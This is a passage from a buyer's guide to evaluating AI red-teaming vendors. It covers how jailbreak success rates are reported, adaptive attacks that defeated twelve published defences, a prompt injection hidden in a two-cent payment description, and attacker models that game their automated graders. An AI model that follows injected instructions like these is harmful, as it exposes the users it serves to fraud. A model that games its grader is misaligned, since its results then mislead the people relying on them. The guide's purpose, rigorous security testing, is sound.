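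The calculation assumes that the tested goals were drawn independently from those that matter to the buyer. Fifty rewordings of one request are closer to one independent goal than to fifty.

### Four advertised rates

Both very high and very low attack success rates can help security companies sell their products. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Schulhoff describes a sales cycle in which an automated attack tool exposes weaknesses in a company's AI system and a filter is then offered as the remedy, though he warns that this account is somewhat speculative. Of the four claims below, two advertise very high rates and two advertise very low ones.

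Cisco announced in January 2025 that its researchers, working with the University of Pennsylvania, had jailbroken the model DeepSeek R1 with a 100% success rate. Zscaler, another security company, said in a 2026 press release that 100% of enterprise AI systems were vulnerable to breach, based on tests in its *ThreatLabz 2026 AI Security Report*. Among defensive products, the page for CrowdStrike's *Falcon Guardian* advertises 99% "detection efficacy" against prompt attacks. Gray Swan's *AI Threat Detection & Response That Adapts Faster Than Attackers*, the page for its Agent Shield filter, advertises a 99.98% block rate "against real adversaries". The table lists what each company discloses on those pages and in the Zscaler report.

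| | Cisco, 100% | Zscaler, 100% | CrowdStrike, 99% | Gray Swan, 99.98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target and configuration | DeepSeek R1 at temperature 0; instructions and filters missing | AI systems in "25+" company environments; configurations missing | The filter; the application behind it missing | The filter; the agent behind it missing |
| Prompts | 50 drawn at random from HarmBench, a public benchmark, plus an automatic jailbreaking algorithm | Categories and attack styles; actual prompts missing | "Internal benchmark"; contents missing | Missing |
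| Tries per goal | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Judge | Automatic detection of refusals, with human checks | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Sample size | 50 prompts | About 199,000 completed attacks | Missing | Missing |

Cisco disclosed the most, and its result holds up best. Its attacks on DeepSeek's R1 succeeded 50 times out of 50, so the true rate under the same conditions is probably above 94%. SecurityWeek lists the six models Cisco tested. Attacks succeeded 26% of the time against OpenAI's o1 and 36% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*, and 96% against Meta's Llama 3.1, according to Futurism. The gap between R1 and o1 is far too large to be chance. But R1 and Llama differ by two prompts, and o1 and Claude by five, and chance could explain either difference in samples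 of 50.

The missing number of tries matters even though the temperature was 0. At that setting a model gives much the same reply to the same prompt, so repeating a prompt gains little, but an algorithm that rewrites its prompts can still make many attempts. Cisco counted a behaviour as a success if the algorithm found any jailbreak for it. The company also described success as an "affirmative answer", which is a weaker standard than an answer that would help a criminal.

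Cisco went beyond its data when it suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods may have compromised the model's safety, since Llama 3.1, from one of the world's richest companies, did almost as badly. The announcement's opening summary also recommended third-party guardrails, a kind of product that Cisco sells. A bank considering building on R1 could fairly have concluded that it should not rely on the model's own refusals. The test did not show whether a finished chatbot, with its own instructions and login checks, would give an attacker access to a customer's account.

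Zscaler's 100%, by contrast, is the share of systems with at least one critical failure after an average of as many as 8,000 completed attacks per environment. A system that fails once in a thousand attacks has a 99.97% chance of failing at least once in 8,000. Almost any system would fail under that much testing, so the 100% does little to distinguish good systems from bad ones.

Zscaler also does not define "critical", and its most common failures include off-topic replies (47%) and what it calls "competitor check" (45%), ahead of privacy violations (33%) and phishing (30%). The press release refers to breaches, but the report's breakdown lists security failures in 64 of 95 "pairs", a unit the report does not explain. A chart of eight attack strategies gives the same sample size, 135,443, for each one, but eight samples of that size would total about five times the 222,000 attacks in the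 whole study. Trade press such as CIO Dive repeated that the median system suffered its first major failure after 16 minutes. That figure depends on how fast the scanner sends its attacks and in what order.

A buyer can learn less from the two protection claims. CrowdStrike (2025) credited the technology of Pangea, an AI security firm it was buying, with "up to 99% efficacy". The later *Falcon Guardian* page gives 99% without the "up to". Both claims have footnotes citing internal benchmark testing. If the benchmark consists of attacks that were already public when CrowdStrike built the filter, the figure may be a poor guide to how well the filter stops an attacker who adapts to it. Even if the figure is accurate, a filter that misses 1% of independent attempts gives an attacker a 50% chance of getting through within 69 tries.

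Gray Swan's 99.98% block rate means one miss in 5,000 attacks. To rule out a worse miss rate with the usual 95% confidence, the company would need about 15,000 independent attacks without a miss. The company may well have that data, since the page mentions 1.8 million attack simulations, but the page does not connect them to the block rate.

Neither company states how often its filter blocks innocent messages. A filter that blocked everything would have a perfect block rate. At a bank with 100,000 customer messages a day, a filter with a 1% false alarm rate would block a thousand of them.

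### How one set of attacks yields several rates

The denominator of a success rate deserves as much scrutiny as the judge, as Gray Swan's public contests show. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports on tests of 50 AI agents in the company's online arena. Attackers broke all 50, a success rate of 100% per agent, and produced one policy violation in every 25 chats, a rate of 4% per chat. Both figures are correct. An attacker with a 4% chance per chat would succeed at least once in 100 chats about 98% of the time.

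The 4% also helps in interpreting the 99.98%. If "blocked" means only that the attack did not succeed, an agent with no filter would have blocked about 96% of those chats. Going from 96% to 99.98% would still cut successful attacks by a factor of 200. But a buyer needs to know whether Gray Swan counted all attacks or only those that would otherwise have worked, and on which agents.

A stricter definition of success also lowers the rate. In a later contest, described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), participants attacked AI agents by prompt injection. Gray Swan counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and concealed it from the user. More than 272,000 attempts against 13 models yielded 8,648 successes, or about 3%. If an agent had leaked a password but told the user, the attack would have counted as a failure. That rule is sensible for studying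 hidden attacks, but a bank would want to count the leak either way.

### One model, two test protocols

Some vendors publish far more detail. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a later Cisco study, tested 15 commercial models with single-turn and multi-turn attacks. In the single-turn test, each model received 2,006 separate prompts. In the multi-turn test, the attacker could respond to refusals, take on a persona or gradually escalate its requests.

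The single-turn prompts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 2.74% of cases, and the multi-turn attacks in 24.68%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the opposite pattern, with rates of about 34% for single-turn prompts and 7.89% for multi-turn attacks. A buyer would pick GPT-5.4 based on the single-turn test and Nova based on the multi-turn test, which is probably the better guide for a chatbot that holds conversations.

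Settings changed the rate even more. Multi-turn attacks on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 88.30% of the time with its reasoning mode off and 43.47% with it on. A vendor that reports a rate for "Grok 4.1 Fast" without naming the mode omits a setting that changed the result by nearly 45 percentage points.

Conley and Chang also state the limits of their figures. They tested models without the instructions and filters of a finished product. Cisco's team deliberately included prompts with high success rates, so the results do not estimate how often such failures occur in ordinary use. The study did not assess how reliable the judging was, which is a serious gap because unequal judge error can distort a ranking. Their margins of error may also be too narrow for the multi-turn results. The 6,986 multi-turn attacks came from only 1,456 conversations, fewer than 100 per model, and attacks within one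 conversation may well succeed or fail together.

### Comparisons that hold up

An attack success rate is most useful for tracking one system over time under a fixed protocol. Suppose the vendor achieves 30 of 200 goals against the bank's chatbot before a repair and 6 of the same 200 afterwards, with the same number of tries and the same judge. The fall from 15% to 3% is much larger than chance would explain.

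An imperfect judge matters less when comparing results before and after a repair, provided its error rates stay the same. The observed change is then the true change multiplied by (TPR − FPR). With the judge from the earlier example, a true fall from 20% to 5% would appear as a fall from 26% to 14%, which is smaller than the real improvement but in the right direction. But the repair may change how the chatbot refuses, and this may change the judge's error rates, so someone should check a fresh sample of verdicts by hand. The bank's engineers may also have fixed the chatbot's failures on the 200 goals and little else. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a developer whose new model was trained on the benchmark, which makes the benchmark invalid for comparing the two versions. The vendor can guard against this by holding some goals back until the retest.

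Trying the same attack on a newer model can also show that a developer hasn't fixed a known weakness. *Security Stress Test*, a study from the research group FAR.AI, reports success rates of 98% to 100% for low-skill attackers against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. It also reports that a public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged. This finding is more informative than the percentages because a buyer can conclude from it that DeepSeek had left a known weakness open, without comparing the success rate to anyone else's.

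The bank can also estimate how often the chatbot misbehaves in normal service by drawing test messages at random from real customer traffic and measuring the single-try rate. An adversarial test cannot provide that estimate, because attackers do not choose their messages at random.

Comparing vendors by their rates is much harder. If one vendor reports 60% against the bank's chatbot and another reports 20%, the first may have better attackers, but it may equally have chosen easier goals, made more tries or used a more lenient judge. To compare their skill, the bank would have to give both the same target, goals and number of tries, and judge the results itself. It can learn almost nothing about which vendor is better from rates they achieved on different clients' systems.

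### Facts to demand beside any rate

According to Help Net Security, OWASP's guide for buyers warns against scores that come without an explanation of how to reproduce them, and it suggests separate measures for systems that act, such as the rate of unsafe tool calls. A vendor that has kept proper records should be able to supply the following for any rate it quotes:

- The exact target, with the model version, instructions, filters, tools and settings, and any differences from the live product.
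- The goals, how the vendor chose them, and enough of the actual prompts for the buyer to see whether they are harmful.
- The attacker's access, and whether the attacker could change the attack in response to the target's replies.
- The number of tries per goal, with the single-try rate alongside the K-try rate.
- The rule for success and the judge that applied it, with the judge's TPR and FPR on a hand-checked sample of this target's replies.
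- The counts behind the percentage and a margin of error, including any attacks the vendor left out. Zscaler's total, for instance, shrank by about 23,000 attacks that did not complete without error.
- For a filter, the share of harmless messages that it blocked in the same test.

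## Did the vendor find new attacks or rerun public ones?

Even a vendor that discloses everything about its success rate may have tested the bank's chatbot only with prompts that anyone can download. A *static attack* is an existing attack that the tester sends unchanged. In an *adaptive attack*, the tester changes the attack in response to the target's defences, for example by trying another approach after reading a refusal. A good test includes both, but static attacks are so cheap that a bank shouldn't pay an expert's fee for them.

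### How a library of jailbreaks works

Researchers and hobbyists publish jailbreaks in papers, on forums and in free testing tools, and vendors collect them into libraries. Many are templates with a gap for the forbidden request, so six templates and 1,000 requests give 6,000 prompts. OWASP recommends pairing each prompt with an automatic check where possible, such as a search for phone numbers in the reply. Software can then send the prompts and sort most of the replies without anyone reading them. Many tools also swap in synonyms, change the format or encode the text. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* describes another common approach, combining harmful requests and jailbreak tactics at random from open pools.

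Rerunning a library of public attacks mostly takes computing time. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that its automated system processes about 120 prompts and replies a minute. At that speed, 6,000 prompts would take about 50 minutes, and the vendor could reuse the library for its next client. Tailoring the attacks to a client's data and tools takes much longer, because someone first has to understand the client's system.

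### Why old attacks lose force

Once a jailbreak is public, developers can train models to refuse it and filters to catch it. *JailMeter* (2026) ran 11 published jailbreak methods against 12 models from the GPT and Llama families, and success rates were generally lower on the newer models. Success rates were also low on some smaller models, but often because those models could not follow a jailbreak's complicated instructions.

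Static templates now rarely work against some leading models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) sent 7,826 harmful requests to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, each in six static disguises such as encodings and role-play templates. Of the 46,956 attempts on each model, 0.17% succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. Franco also used tree search, which develops several versions of a prompt at once and drops the weak ones. It is a form of the write, score and revise loop common in automated platforms. Tree search succeeded for 8.5% of the requests against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5.

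The gap is smaller than these percentages suggest, because the static rate counts each disguise of a request as a separate attempt, while the tree search rate counts several tries at a request as one. But even if the 80 static successes against Opus 4.8 all involved different requests, they would cover only 1% of the requests, so tree search still did about eight times better. A vendor that replayed these templates against a chatbot built on either model would probably report almost no successful attacks.

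A model may also learn to recognise the style of known jailbreaks without getting better at recognising harm. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent eight freely downloadable models a set of harmful requests, first plain and then disguised by known jailbreaks. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the disguised requests, possibly because they were refusing the disguise itself. A tester can check for this by putting a harmless question into the same jailbreak template. If the model refuses that too, a harmful request in an unfamiliar disguise may well get through.

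### Twelve defences that passed their original tests

The best-known evidence on adaptive attacks is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The team attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The creators of most of these defences had reported near-zero attack success rates, but the team's adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

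The defences were of four kinds: extra instructions to the model, training against known attacks, separate filters, and hidden checks that an attacker supposedly does not know about. The automated attacks all used a similar loop. For some defences, the team also trained the attacker model on its own results. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that none merely exploited a fault in the scoring. (Human competitors also broke every scenario they were given.)

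Two of the defences rely on instructions alone. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special symbols and tells the model to focus on it, while Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. The team tested both on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which AI agents carry out simulated office tasks. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences.

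Those headline figures depend on the model behind the defence, as the table shows. Each cell gives the success rate of a static attack, then that of the adaptive search. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 100% | 5% → 96% |
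| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 28% → 99% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 25% → 100% | 4% → 99% |

The static attack was enough to show that Spotlighting hardly helped on Gemini. A vendor that replayed the same attack on GPT-5 Mini would have reported an attack success rate of zero with or without a defence, even though the search succeeded against the undefended model in three quarters of the scenarios.

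These rates rose partly because the search could make up to 800 queries in each scenario, while the static test used one template. When the search succeeded, it took a median of between 13 and 74 queries, depending on the model and defence. The attackers also had more help than a real fraudster might get. Against filters, the search had access to the filter's confidence score. Against MELON, a defence that compares an agent's actions in two runs, the search succeeded 76% of the time on Llama when the attackers didn't know the design and 95% of the time when they knew it fully.

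An earlier experiment provides better evidence that adapting an attack matters, independent of the number of tries. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes attacks on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted existing prompt injections much better than its predecessor. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute developed new attacks for this model on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on others they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing one. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other settings, including a bank.

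An adaptive attack can use known ideas. When Nasr and colleagues reviewed the strategies their search had tried, they noticed none that hadn't already appeared in the literature or on the internet. Tree search is also a published method, but it generates new prompts for each target. Whether a vendor adapted its methods to the buyer's system therefore matters more than whether those methods are secret.

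### The case for replaying old attacks

Replaying attacks is a sound *regression test*, a repeated test that checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. A chatbot can change whenever the bank edits its instructions or the developer updates the model, and an update can make it more vulnerable. Franco also tried an attack that rephrases each request once to make it more persuasive, without using the target's replies. It succeeded for 0.42% of requests against Fable 5 and 7.63% against its successor, Fable 5.1. A different attacker model wrote the prompts for the second test, so some of the increase may be due to better prompts, a possibility that replaying the original prompts would have ruled out.

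Wei and colleagues suggest turning confirmed findings into regression tests, which the bank could keep using after the engagement. OWASP advises rerunning tests regularly, at least before deployment, and updating the attacks as the state of the art changes.

Public attacks also still work on many systems. In tests by Maple and colleagues, known jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65% on average, and by about 21 percentage points on the three smaller models. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) automatically rebuilt 30 published attacks, and 20 succeeded at least half the time against six or more of ten models. These rates are far higher than Franco's for static templates, probably because the models and attacks differed. The term "public attack" covers both old templates that no longer work well and recent methods that generate new prompts.

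Criminals can download the same attack libraries as vendors, so OWASP tells testers to assume that attackers know every attack in them. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters which fail against adaptive attacks can still stop unsophisticated ones. A bank would be foolish to skip rerunning public attacks, because doing so takes little effort and any jailbreak that works reveals a flaw that any stranger could exploit.

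### Checking a report for novelty

A buyer can start by comparing the vendor's prompts with public collections such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and with the attacks that come with free testing tools. The buyer should decode or translate disguised prompts first, and should count lightly edited copies as matches. A match shows that the prompt was already public, but the lack of a match shows little, because the vendor may have reworded a public prompt or taken one from a private library that it uses on every client. Unpublished prompts can also rely on known techniques. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the benchmark by Maple and colleagues, keeps its attack prompts secret so that developers cannot train against them, but it took all the techniques from existing work.

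The next step is to group the findings by the technique that made them work, regardless of wording. MLCommons has published a scheme of 17 mechanisms, such as role play, that classifies each attack by its dominant mechanism. Real jailbreaks usually combine techniques, though. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), most of the conversations that people labelled by technique received several labels. A bank could give each finding one main label for counting and note the others beside it. It would also need its own categories for long conversations and misuse of tools, since the MLCommons scheme covers only single messages.

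The bank should also record which check failed. The same technique, such as a false claim of authority, might get the chatbot to change a phone number in one conversation and unfreeze a card in another, and the engineers may have to fix the two failures separately.

Finally, the buyer can ask which findings depend on its own data, tools or rules. A simple check is to replace the bank's name in a finding with an airline's. If the finding still makes sense, the vendor could have written it before seeing the chatbot. Blue41's attack through a payment description would not make sense for an airline, because it depends on how the bank's assistant reads transactions.

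### Forty findings, five techniques

Suppose the bank's vendor delivers a report with 40 findings, all of them true. The bank's engineers sort them as follows.

| Main technique | Findings | Prompt matches a public one | Depends on the bank's data, tools or rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 18 | 15 | 0 |
| Encoded requests | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| False claims of authority | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Instructions in payment descriptions | 4 | 0 | 4 |
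| Approving a transfer with a newly changed phone number | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 40 | 26 | 9 |

Matching leaves 14 prompts that appear in no public collection, but they contain only two new techniques, so the vendor would be overstating its work if it advertised 14 original attacks. Seven of the prompts are role play or false claims of authority in new words. The other seven use the two new techniques, and the prompts for each technique may all exploit a single missing check. The bank has therefore bought two discoveries that required someone to study its system, along with the results of public attacks that it could have rerun itself.

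The bank should not prioritize repairs by novelty. Suppose the two false claims of authority that depend on the bank's tools both came from a public template, to which the tester added a request to change a customer's phone number. They would be among the most urgent findings in the report despite being among the least original, because anyone could repeat them. If none of the 40 findings had been specific to the bank, it would have good reason to ask how the vendor's experts spent their time.

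### Novelty scores and how to game them

Some automated systems come with a novelty score. Wei and colleagues had experts rate the novelty of each weakness from 1 to 10, and measured how much the findings differed from the system's starting prompts and from public attack patterns. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, their system found 47 weaknesses, while public templates found 18 with the same number of queries. They counted 12 of the 47 as novel, so even a system built to search for new attacks mostly found variations on known ones.

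Diversity measures how much a vendor's attacks differ from each other, not whether they are new, so a vendor could have copied every attack in a very diverse set. Diversity still matters because automated attackers that learn by trial and error tend to settle on a narrow range of tricks that work, as Help Net Security notes. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) therefore recommends tracking how varied the attacks are alongside their success rate. When Wei and colleagues removed their system's diversity requirement, its findings fell from 47 to 39 and the novel ones from 12 to 6.

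Researchers often measure diversity by wording. The main score in *PersonaTeaming* (2026) is

diversity = 1 − Self-BLEU,

where Self-BLEU measures how many words and short phrases each prompt shares with the others. Two harmless questions show the problem. "Please tell me the branch's opening hours" and "When does your office open?" have no words in common, so they count as completely different. "Show me the transactions on my account" and "Show me the transactions on her account" count as near duplicates, although only the second tests whether the chatbot protects other customers. A vendor could raise its score by running every prompt through a paraphrasing tool.

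A common alternative is to compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. Paraphrases score as similar, which removes the easiest way to cheat. But *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) points out that attacks with distant embeddings don't necessarily differ in style or risk. The same role-play trick applied to mortgages, tax and card fraud could look like three distinct attacks because the subjects differ.

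An attacker model rewarded by an automated grader may find weaknesses in the grader rather than in the target, as *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns. A "novel" attack of this kind would be a false finding. A buyer who receives a novelty score should ask what the vendor compared the attacks with and have someone read a sample of the highest-scoring attacks.

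## Can the buyer reproduce the findings?

Suppose the vendor reports that the bank's chatbot changed a customer's phone number without an identity check. The bank's engineers paste in the same message, but the chatbot refuses. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) gives three possible explanations for a failure to reproduce a finding. The original claim may be wrong, the second team may have done something differently, or the system may have changed in between. With a randomised system, the second attempt may also fail by chance.

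### Repeating, reproducing and rediscovering

The quickest check is for the vendor to repeat the attack on the same copy of the chatbot with the same settings. This shows whether the success was a fluke, but it cannot reveal a fault in the vendor's set-up, such as a test account with too many permissions.

The bank's engineers can find such a fault by reproducing the attack in their own environment from the written report. Their success rate probably won't match the reported one exactly. *Jailbreak Foundry* rebuilt published attacks and followed the originals closely, but one attack's success rate differed from the published figure by 13.5 points and another's by 6.3 points in the opposite direction.

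A different tester might also find the same weakness with another method. If one tester gets the phone number changed by claiming to be in a training mode, and another does it by putting text in a payment description, the fault is probably a missing identity check rather than a particular wording, so the engineers know what to repair. If the second tester fails, the first finding is still valid.

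### Why the same attack works once and then fails

One reason a finding may not reproduce is that models choose their words partly at random, and more so at higher temperature settings. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, at four temperatures. Depending on the model, the verdict (refused, partly complied or complied) changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts. On one model, most copyright requests gave unstable results, while none of the 15 prompts about self-harm did. Attacks that rely on a plausible excuse may be similarly unstable, because they too are borderline cases for refusal.

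Temperature can affect reproducibility even when it doesn't change the average success rate. In Chouldechova and colleagues' experiment on Llama 2, higher temperatures spread out the success rates of individual requests, so more requests worked only some of the time.

Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove all the variation. In Larsen's test, 5% to 12% of prompts still got different verdicts at that setting, though some of those changes came from the judge. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the variation in replies mainly to the way servers process requests in batches. The batch size varies with the load, which slightly changes the arithmetic, and a tiny difference can change which word the model picks. In one test of a large open model at temperature 0, one harmless prompt produced 80 different replies in 1,000 runs.

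The model may also have changed since the vendor's test. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that the name "deepseek-chat" had covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes from hourly checks on 189 model services over more than four months. A dated version name is safer than a general one, but Abraham and Bucknall looked at nine developers and found no way for an outsider to verify that the model behind a name was the one the developer had evaluated.

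The service behind a model name can change even when the name includes a date. Ristea and Mavroudis sent OpenAI the same request 11,600 times for each of four such models over two months. The replies included a label meant to identify the service's configuration, and each model returned between 37 and 163 different labels. OpenAI does not publicly explain exactly what the label covers, so a new label does not prove that the model behaves differently.

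Results can also vary because of filters, which a provider can change without changing the model. Filters also differ between hosts. Microsoft's Azure service adds content filters by default that OpenAI's own service lacks, according to Abraham and Bucknall. If the vendor tested through one service and the bank's engineers use the other, they are attacking different systems.

Finally, the chatbot may be responding to more than the latest message. An attack that worked after ten friendly exchanges may fail as an opening line. Some assistants also store facts about a user between conversations. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) describes how an attacker can use ordinary conversation to plant a background story that later makes a harmful request look justified. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) reports that even harmless long-term memories made models substantially less safe. An engineer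 who starts with a fresh account would miss both effects.

### The record that makes a finding checkable

The vendor can rule out most of these explanations in advance by keeping a proper record. The record for the phone-number finding might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | The dated name, the host, and whether the tester used the website or a programming interface |
| System instructions | The full text, or the bank's version number for it |
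| Settings | Temperature, filters, tool permissions and any fixed random seed |
| Transcript | Every message and reply from the start of the session, including refusals, and any stored memory |
| Tool calls | The command that changed the number, with the account record before and after |
| Date | Day, time and time zone of each attempt |
| Attempts | 20, each in a new session with the account reset |
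| Successes | 7 |
| Scoring rule | Success means that the number in the database changed without an identity check |

Existing forms for reporting AI flaws often ask for much less. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 reporting systems and found that most asked only for the model's name, or left further details to an open text box. Developers said they also needed the version, how the user reached the model and the user's location. The form designed for the paper has optional fields for a session identifier, steps to reproduce the flaw and statistical evidence, which a 2024 DEF CON contest also asked participants to provide.

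If a model judged the attempts, the record should include the judge's version and instructions. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends running the judge several times on the same replies, which separates variation in the judge's verdicts from variation in the chatbot's replies. The bank can do this with saved transcripts, without attacking the chatbot again.

According to Help Net Security, OWASP's guide for buyers expects vendors to keep logs that allow "deterministic replay" of multi-step attacks. A log can't guarantee the same reply from a model on someone else's servers. *SoK* (2025), which presents a framework for testing attacks and defences, treats results from such models as measurements taken at a particular time. The bank can replay an attack exactly on a model it runs itself, if the hardware and software stay the same. In either case, regardless of the model's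 reply, the engineers can resend the logged command to the bank's account software. If the software changes the phone number again, they have confirmed that it lacks its own identity check.

### How many reruns are enough?

For an attack that succeeds with probability p per attempt, the engineers have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success once (1 − p)^n, the chance that all n attempts fail, drops to 5%. That takes

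n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

attempts, rounded up. The table also shows how easily ten reruns can mislead.

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success | Chance that ten attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 7 | 1% |
| 10% | 29 | 35% |
| 1% | 299 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 99% |

The engineers should allow for about 15 reruns to reproduce the finding. Seven should be enough at the reported rate of 7 in 20, but 20 attempts give only a rough estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be as low as 18%.

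The number of attempts matters most when the vendor shows a single success. A screenshot of one changed phone number could come from one attempt or from 200. If it took 200, the best estimate of the success rate is 0.5%, and the engineers would need 598 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it again. Twenty reruns would probably all fail, and that wouldn't show the finding was false. In that case, the account record from the original attempt is better evidence than any practical number of reruns.

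The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, so the engineers should start each one in a new session and restore the account and any stored memory to their recorded state. At temperature 0, replies vary little, so 299 reruns give less information than the formula implies.

### Retesting a repair

A repair is incomplete if the attack succeeds even once afterward, but a few failed attempts are weak evidence that the repair worked. If an attack worked 10% of the time and the bank's edit to the chatbot's instructions had no effect, there would still be a 35% chance that all ten reruns would fail. The vendor needs 29 reruns to reduce that chance to 5%.

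Even then, the bank has evidence only that the rate has fallen. If the edit cut the rate from 10% to 2%, there would still be a 56% chance that 29 reruns would all fail. To argue that the rate is now below 1%, the vendor needs 299 reruns with no successes.

A silent update can also make a useless repair look successful. To guard against this, the bank can keep an unrepaired copy of the chatbot and attack both copies on the same day. If the attack now fails on the unrepaired copy too, something other than the repair has probably changed. If it succeeds 7 times out of 20 on the unrepaired copy and 0 times out of 20 on the repaired one, the repair has almost certainly helped. If the repair had no effect, all seven successes would fall on the unrepaired copy only 0.4% of the time. With only two successes, both on the unrepaired copy, that figure is 24%, and the vendor should run more attempts.

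*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that companies rerun their tests before they accept any model update, and block the update if the results fall below a set standard. That works only if the provider lets them stay on the old version in the meantime.

### Why a rare success can still matter

An attack that works once in a hundred attempts is hard to reproduce but may be easy to exploit, because a criminal can try it on many people and doesn't need it to work on any particular one. Blue41's testers, for example, hid instructions in the description of a two-cent payment. A criminal could send such a payment to 1,000 customers for $20. If all of them later asked the chatbot about their transactions and the attack worked 1% of the time, about ten would see the fake login request.

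Some programmes for reporting flaws exclude attacks like this. OpenAI (2026) launched a bug bounty in March that accepts attacks using planted text to hijack someone's AI agent only if they work at least 50% of the time. The threshold is understandable for a company sorting reports from the public, since attacks that usually succeed are quick to check, but a bank that applied it to its vendor's findings would discard the two-cent attack.

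The bank should estimate how many attempts an attacker could make and how much damage one success would do. A flaw that works in 1% of attempts matters much less if every attempt requires a phone call to a human employee. For the same reason, a vendor should report a rare success with its true rate rather than omit it because it didn't recur.

### Four hundred runs against one target

AI agents that carry out attacks vary from run to run as well. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, had four models each attack the same server 100 times. The server ran conventional software, not an AI system, and had three deliberate weaknesses: a web shop whose database would run an attacker's commands, a remote login with a weak password, and a file service that let anyone read confidential files. Each run lasted up to 25 rounds. In each round, the model proposed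 a command, a control program ran it, and the model saw the output.

| Model | Runs that exploited all three services | Different sequences of attack phases | Runs that tried a stolen password on another service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 48 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 28 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 98 | 49 |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 25 | 69 | 57 |

These are older and mostly small models, so their success rates are a poor guide to current tools, but the variation between runs is more instructive. A buyer who paid for a single run with GPT-4o-mini would have had a 44% chance of getting a report that missed at least one of three simple weaknesses. Earlier studies of such agents typically ran each model one to ten times. Erdem recommends at least 30 runs. With 30, the margin of error is still about 18 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%.

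Claude's row should be read separately, and the reasons also show the value of a full record. All 39 of its failures were in runs that Anthropic's overloaded servers had cut short. An early draft of the study counted the server errors as refusals by the model, and Erdem corrected this only after rechecking the logs. He also found that Claude had run at a temperature of 1.0 and the other models at 0.3, because the control program never set a value for Claude. Claude's count of 28 sequences is therefore not comparable with the other models' counts.

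Among the other three, Gemini was the most consistent and the least varied. GPT-4o-mini succeeded less often but hardly ever took the same path twice. In about half its runs, it tried to log in remotely with a password found in the exposed files, which Gemini never did. Part of the difference in variety may come from run length, since GPT-4o-mini's runs averaged 24 rounds and Gemini's 16. A less consistent model is not always more varied. Qwen had the lowest success rate but took fewer different paths than GPT-4o-mini, often because it declared the job finished too early.

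Three models are too few to establish a general trade-off between consistency and variety. Still, Erdem suggests using a consistent model like Gemini to confirm known weaknesses, which is what a retest requires, and repeated runs of a more varied model like GPT-4o-mini to find as many ways into the system as possible.

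## How do human testers and automated tools compare?

Software can send a chatbot thousands of attacks overnight, while a person might manage a few dozen in a day. Two large studies from 2025 had conflicting results on which approach works better. In one, users who automated their attacks succeeded more often than those who worked by hand, but in the other, a crowd of people beat an automated search.

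### The Crucible data

Crucible is a free website where people practise attacking AI systems. In a typical challenge, a language model has instructions not to reveal a secret, and the user has to extract it. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 Crucible challenges over 400 days. Users could type into a chat window or send their attempts with a program. They solved 69.5% of the challenges on which they used any automation, compared with 47.6% of those they attacked only by hand.

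The same data yield very different success rates depending on what one counts. In the table, a "pair" is one user's work on one challenge.

| What counts as one case | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
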